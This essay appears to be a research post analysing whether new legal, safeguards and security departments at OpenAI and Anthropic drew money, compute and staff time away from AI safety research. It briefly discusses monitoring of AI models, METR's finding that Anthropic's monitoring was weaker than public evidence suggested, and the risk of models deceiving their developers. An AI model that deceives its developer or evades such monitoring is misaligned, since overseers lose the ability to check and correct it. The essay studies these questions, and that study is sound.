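Balesni worked on preserving OpenAI's ability to monitor its models. He believed the company had dismissed all three safety researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns to The Information about the monitoring of OpenAI's new model, Astra. They said the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR.

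OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of violations, but did not describe them. Until it does, outsiders can't judge whether the penalty was fair. A company may have good reasons to keep personnel details private, but the secrecy here also makes it harder for the remaining staff to know what they may safely tell an outside investigator.

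OpenAI kept working with METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce were starting assessments inside the company. This is good evidence against the worst outcome feared in the letter, though it can't show whether employees now speak less freely to the assessors.

David Robinson resigned around the same time. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). Robinson had been at the company for three and a half years and counted himself among its longest-serving employees. OpenAI had about 375 employees in early 2023, so more than nine in ten of its current staff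 must have joined since then.

In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its protections. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's complaint was mainly about how quickly OpenAI moves from one launch to the next, so it offers little evidence about whether lawyers or account reviewers had taken anything from researchers.

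### Anthropic's research groups

Anthropic has kept separate research groups for alignment, interpretability and dangerous capabilities. It has also gained people from OpenAI, including Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment research. The Safeguards Research Team, one of the few groups whose size is known, had ten people in 2025 and works mainly on protections for products. Anthropic's accounts do not separate personnel costs for interpretability researchers from those for sales staff.

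We can also estimate how much of a company's research is about safety from its publications. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 86 posts published on Anthropic's research page from 2021 to 2025 and 59 published on OpenAI's from 2016 to 2025, then used an AI model to estimate from the titles which posts were about safety. Finke found that the safety share had fallen at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI, and thought the two might now rank about equally on their output.

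A reader pointed out a serious flaw in this comparison. Many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which Finke's program had missed. For example, if a company published 30 posts on its main site in a year, 10 of them about safety, the safety share would be 33%. Counting ten more safety posts from a separate site would raise it to 50%. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a new version.

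Another reader objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. If so, the safety share of published work can rise because a company publishes less of its other research. Finke also recognised that a post could represent anything from a short project to a year's work by a large team. He considered the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute grades companies on safety, a much better measure. But its grades also cover matters such as policies and governance, so a company can improve its grade without hiring any researchers.

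In a March 2026 opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats 300 to 400 people, less than a tenth of OpenAI's workforce that month. The estimate depends heavily on who is counted. If it includes Anthropic's safeguards staff and security engineers, they would fill many of the seats, leaving fewer for people who study whether a model might deceive its developer.

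In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

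The review is a warning about the future. As models improve, their limited capabilities will stop providing protection, and Anthropic's research would have to provide it instead. The review is weaker evidence about whether that research had enough resources, because alignment might be too difficult for Anthropic to solve quickly even with twice as many researchers.

### Money

If the new departments had taken money from safety researchers, managers would probably have refused to fund safety jobs or experiments while hiring lawyers and account reviewers. Financial records showing that administrative spending grew while research spending stagnated would also support the claim.

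OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show that it spent about $17 more on research for every extra dollar it spent on administration. Alignment researchers may have received almost none of this increase, but that can't be because administration had used up the money.

Anthropic was even less likely to run out of money. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, and the company had far more than that in the bank.

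OpenAI's finances were under more strain in 2026. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites press reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed. At the middle estimate, the new departments cost OpenAI about $0.3 billion a quarter, less than 3% of the second-quarter loss, so closing them all would hardly have eased the strain.

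Financial pressure can still affect safety teams. Constantin reported in the original article on Preparedness that OpenAI had described the changes as streamlining before a share sale. But nobody seemed to have lost a job, so OpenAI probably saved little money. If the share sale influenced the decision, OpenAI more likely wanted a simpler organisation than lower costs.

### Compute

Lawyers and lobbyists use very little compute, so only the safeguards and security departments could have taken a noticeable amount of it from researchers. The best evidence that they did would be a record of safety experiments delayed because OpenAI or Anthropic needed the chips to screen customers or monitor its own systems.

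Safeguards don't explain Superalignment's shortage of compute. OpenAI's best-documented screening tool in 2023 and early 2024 was a moderation classifier built from a small GPT model, which could hardly have used a fifth of the company's compute. Over the same months, OpenAI was training new models and serving ChatGPT to a fast-growing number of users, and both needed enormous numbers of chips.

By 2026 safety monitoring used enough compute to affect research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack increases the compute needed for the work it covers by about 20%. OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost on to customers.

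Liu specifies that the 20% applies only to inference (the compute a model uses to produce its answers and actions) in the work that OpenAI monitors, so OpenAI is not spending a fifth of all its compute on monitoring. The monitored work includes all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. The overhead also varies a good deal between tasks.

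Safety researchers may also have to use some of their chip time for monitoring. An experiment that needs 1,000 hours of chip time for inference would need about 1,200 with monitoring, so a researcher with the same allowance could do about a sixth less work. But the monitoring might catch a dangerous model before it attacked anyone, and its records could help researchers study how models misbehave.

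In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists alignment research, closer monitoring and more secure research systems as parts of its response.

Liu mentions that some people online suspected the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from a technical delay. But the timing fits OpenAI's explanation fairly well, because the pause followed the Hugging Face attack and the worrying test results from Astra. Altman said the pause would affect later releases, but not the next ones. OpenAI therefore gave up some future product development at a time when investors wanted faster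 growth and Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

### Staff time and attention

There is better evidence that the new departments affected researchers' time and attention than that they affected researchers' funding or access to chips. Good evidence would include alignment researchers moving to product safeguards, managers spending less time on research, or company reviewers delaying or weakening papers.

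Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, told Goldman that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more and more influence over what researchers could publish about the dangers of AGI, with a "chilling effect" on those who tried. But Goldman's article gives no example of a paper that these staff blocked, so it is hard to tell how much research the company lost.

Some of the burden is easier to document. Anthropic took people from "various teams" to work on safeguards for Claude Fable 5, and both companies now require approvals that can slow researchers' access to models. SB 53 and the EU code also call for risk assessments that only technical staff can write. But writing these assessments may be what a dangerous-capabilities team should be doing, and the law can force managers to read them. The assessments take time away from research only when writing them teaches staff nothing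 new.

The October dismissals are harder to classify because OpenAI and Korbak explain them differently. OpenAI said the three employees had violated its information rules, which it had been tightening since 2025 to protect its secrets. By Korbak's account, the company punished him for communicating with an outside safety group that it had invited in. Either way, OpenAI lost three experienced people, two of whom had studied the most serious known incident involving its models.

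### The case that the departments crowded research out

Safety research was so small that the new departments could have crowded it out without consuming a large part of the companies' budgets. OpenAI's new departments cost about $1.3 billion a year at the middle estimate. A twentieth of that would pay for more than 50 researchers at Anthropic's average of roughly $1.2 million per employee. OpenAI's whole AGI safety group had about 30 people before the departures of 2024.

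The departments also need some of the same skills as safety research. Someone who can design a test for deception can probably help build a classifier, and a product manager with a launch date will want the classifier first. Both kinds of work count as safety, so outsiders may not notice effort shifting from research to safeguards.

Crowding out could happen this way, but there is little evidence that it did on a large scale. OpenAI lost much of its AGI safety group in 2024, before most of the later growth in its departments. The best-known people who left complained about products, launches and the company's leaders. Markov had worked on both kinds of safety, but he left OpenAI altogether, and there is no sign that he left because of his moderation work. It is also doubtful that the companies would have spent the money on alignment if they hadn't needed lawyers and reviewers, since both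 could already afford many more researchers than they employed.

### Research that helps sales

The departments may instead have helped research by making it possible to sell the models. Under its own policy, Anthropic could not have released Fable 5 without adequate safeguards, and revenue from its products pays for researchers' salaries and the chips they need.

OpenAI made a related argument in March 2022, citing InstructGPT as an example of commercially useful alignment research. It said the model was popular with developers because they could get the behavior they wanted with fewer examples in each prompt, which left more room for other text. Research on finding information online to give more truthful answers could also improve products. Goldman adds that AGI safety researchers developed some of the most effective ways to keep today's models from writing malware or helping people make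 biological weapons.

These are real benefits, but they cover only the safety problems that customers notice. Customers will pay more for a model that understands instructions, but few will pay more for evidence that it won't deceive its developer five years from now. Interpretability researchers could even find a problem that forces the company to delay a product.

In its 2022 article, OpenAI recognised another limit, which is that satisfying customers does not improve safety when what they want harms other people. An example is a tool that writes endless promotional text and makes reliable information harder to find. OpenAI promised to invest in safety research even when it conflicted with sales.

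Superalignment soon tested this promise. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a method very similar to InstructGPT's, so alignment research had helped create a hugely successful product. Yet Superalignment did not get the compute it had been promised, and serving ChatGPT's users took a great deal of compute. Leike, who co-wrote the 2022 article, resigned in 2024, saying that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

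Revenue makes it possible to pay for safety research, but managers still have to choose to spend it that way. The InstructGPT case supports only the claim that alignment research can pay for itself when it improves current products. Other safety research depends on managers who are willing to fund it without a quick return.

### Competition from training and products

The complaints about Superalignment are mostly about compute, and the largest uses of compute are training models, testing new research ideas and serving customers. A fifth of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research compute in 2025 would be about $2.1 billion. That is more than the middle estimate of the cost of all OpenAI's new departments, so closing them all would not have saved enough to give a team 20% of the company's research compute that year.

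Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of OpenAI's spending on research compute. Frontier companies must also run expensive experiments to find out which ideas work at large scale. This gives managers more freedom than they would have if one training run used nearly all the chips. They can give a safety experiment some of the capacity planned for another experiment, which may delay the next model only slightly. Compute is scarce, but how much of it safety research receives still depends on the company's priorities.

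Competition pushes those decisions towards products and more capable models. Fortune (2026) argued in March that competition had already affected safety at both companies, citing Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to hold back a dangerous model regardless of what others did. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A manager who believes this has an obvious reason to give the next batch of chips to capability research, even if they care a lot about safety.

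Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because Google had legal, security and lobbying departments long before it sold language models. If building such departments were the main problem, safety researchers at DeepMind should have had an easier time than those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Finke wrote that the ones he knew seemed to have more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This evidence is second-hand and comes from an unknown number of people, but it fits the idea that safety research competes for resources mainly with products and capability research. Established legal and communications departments could well be part of the reason for the difficulty with publishing, however.

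Training and product work are the most likely reason that OpenAI's long-term safety researchers ran short of compute. The argument for Anthropic rests mainly on incentives, because its accounts don't separate research compute for safety from research compute for capabilities. OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets for 2023 and 2024 would be much better evidence than the public figures, because they must record how many chips Superalignment asked for, how many it got, and which teams got the rest.
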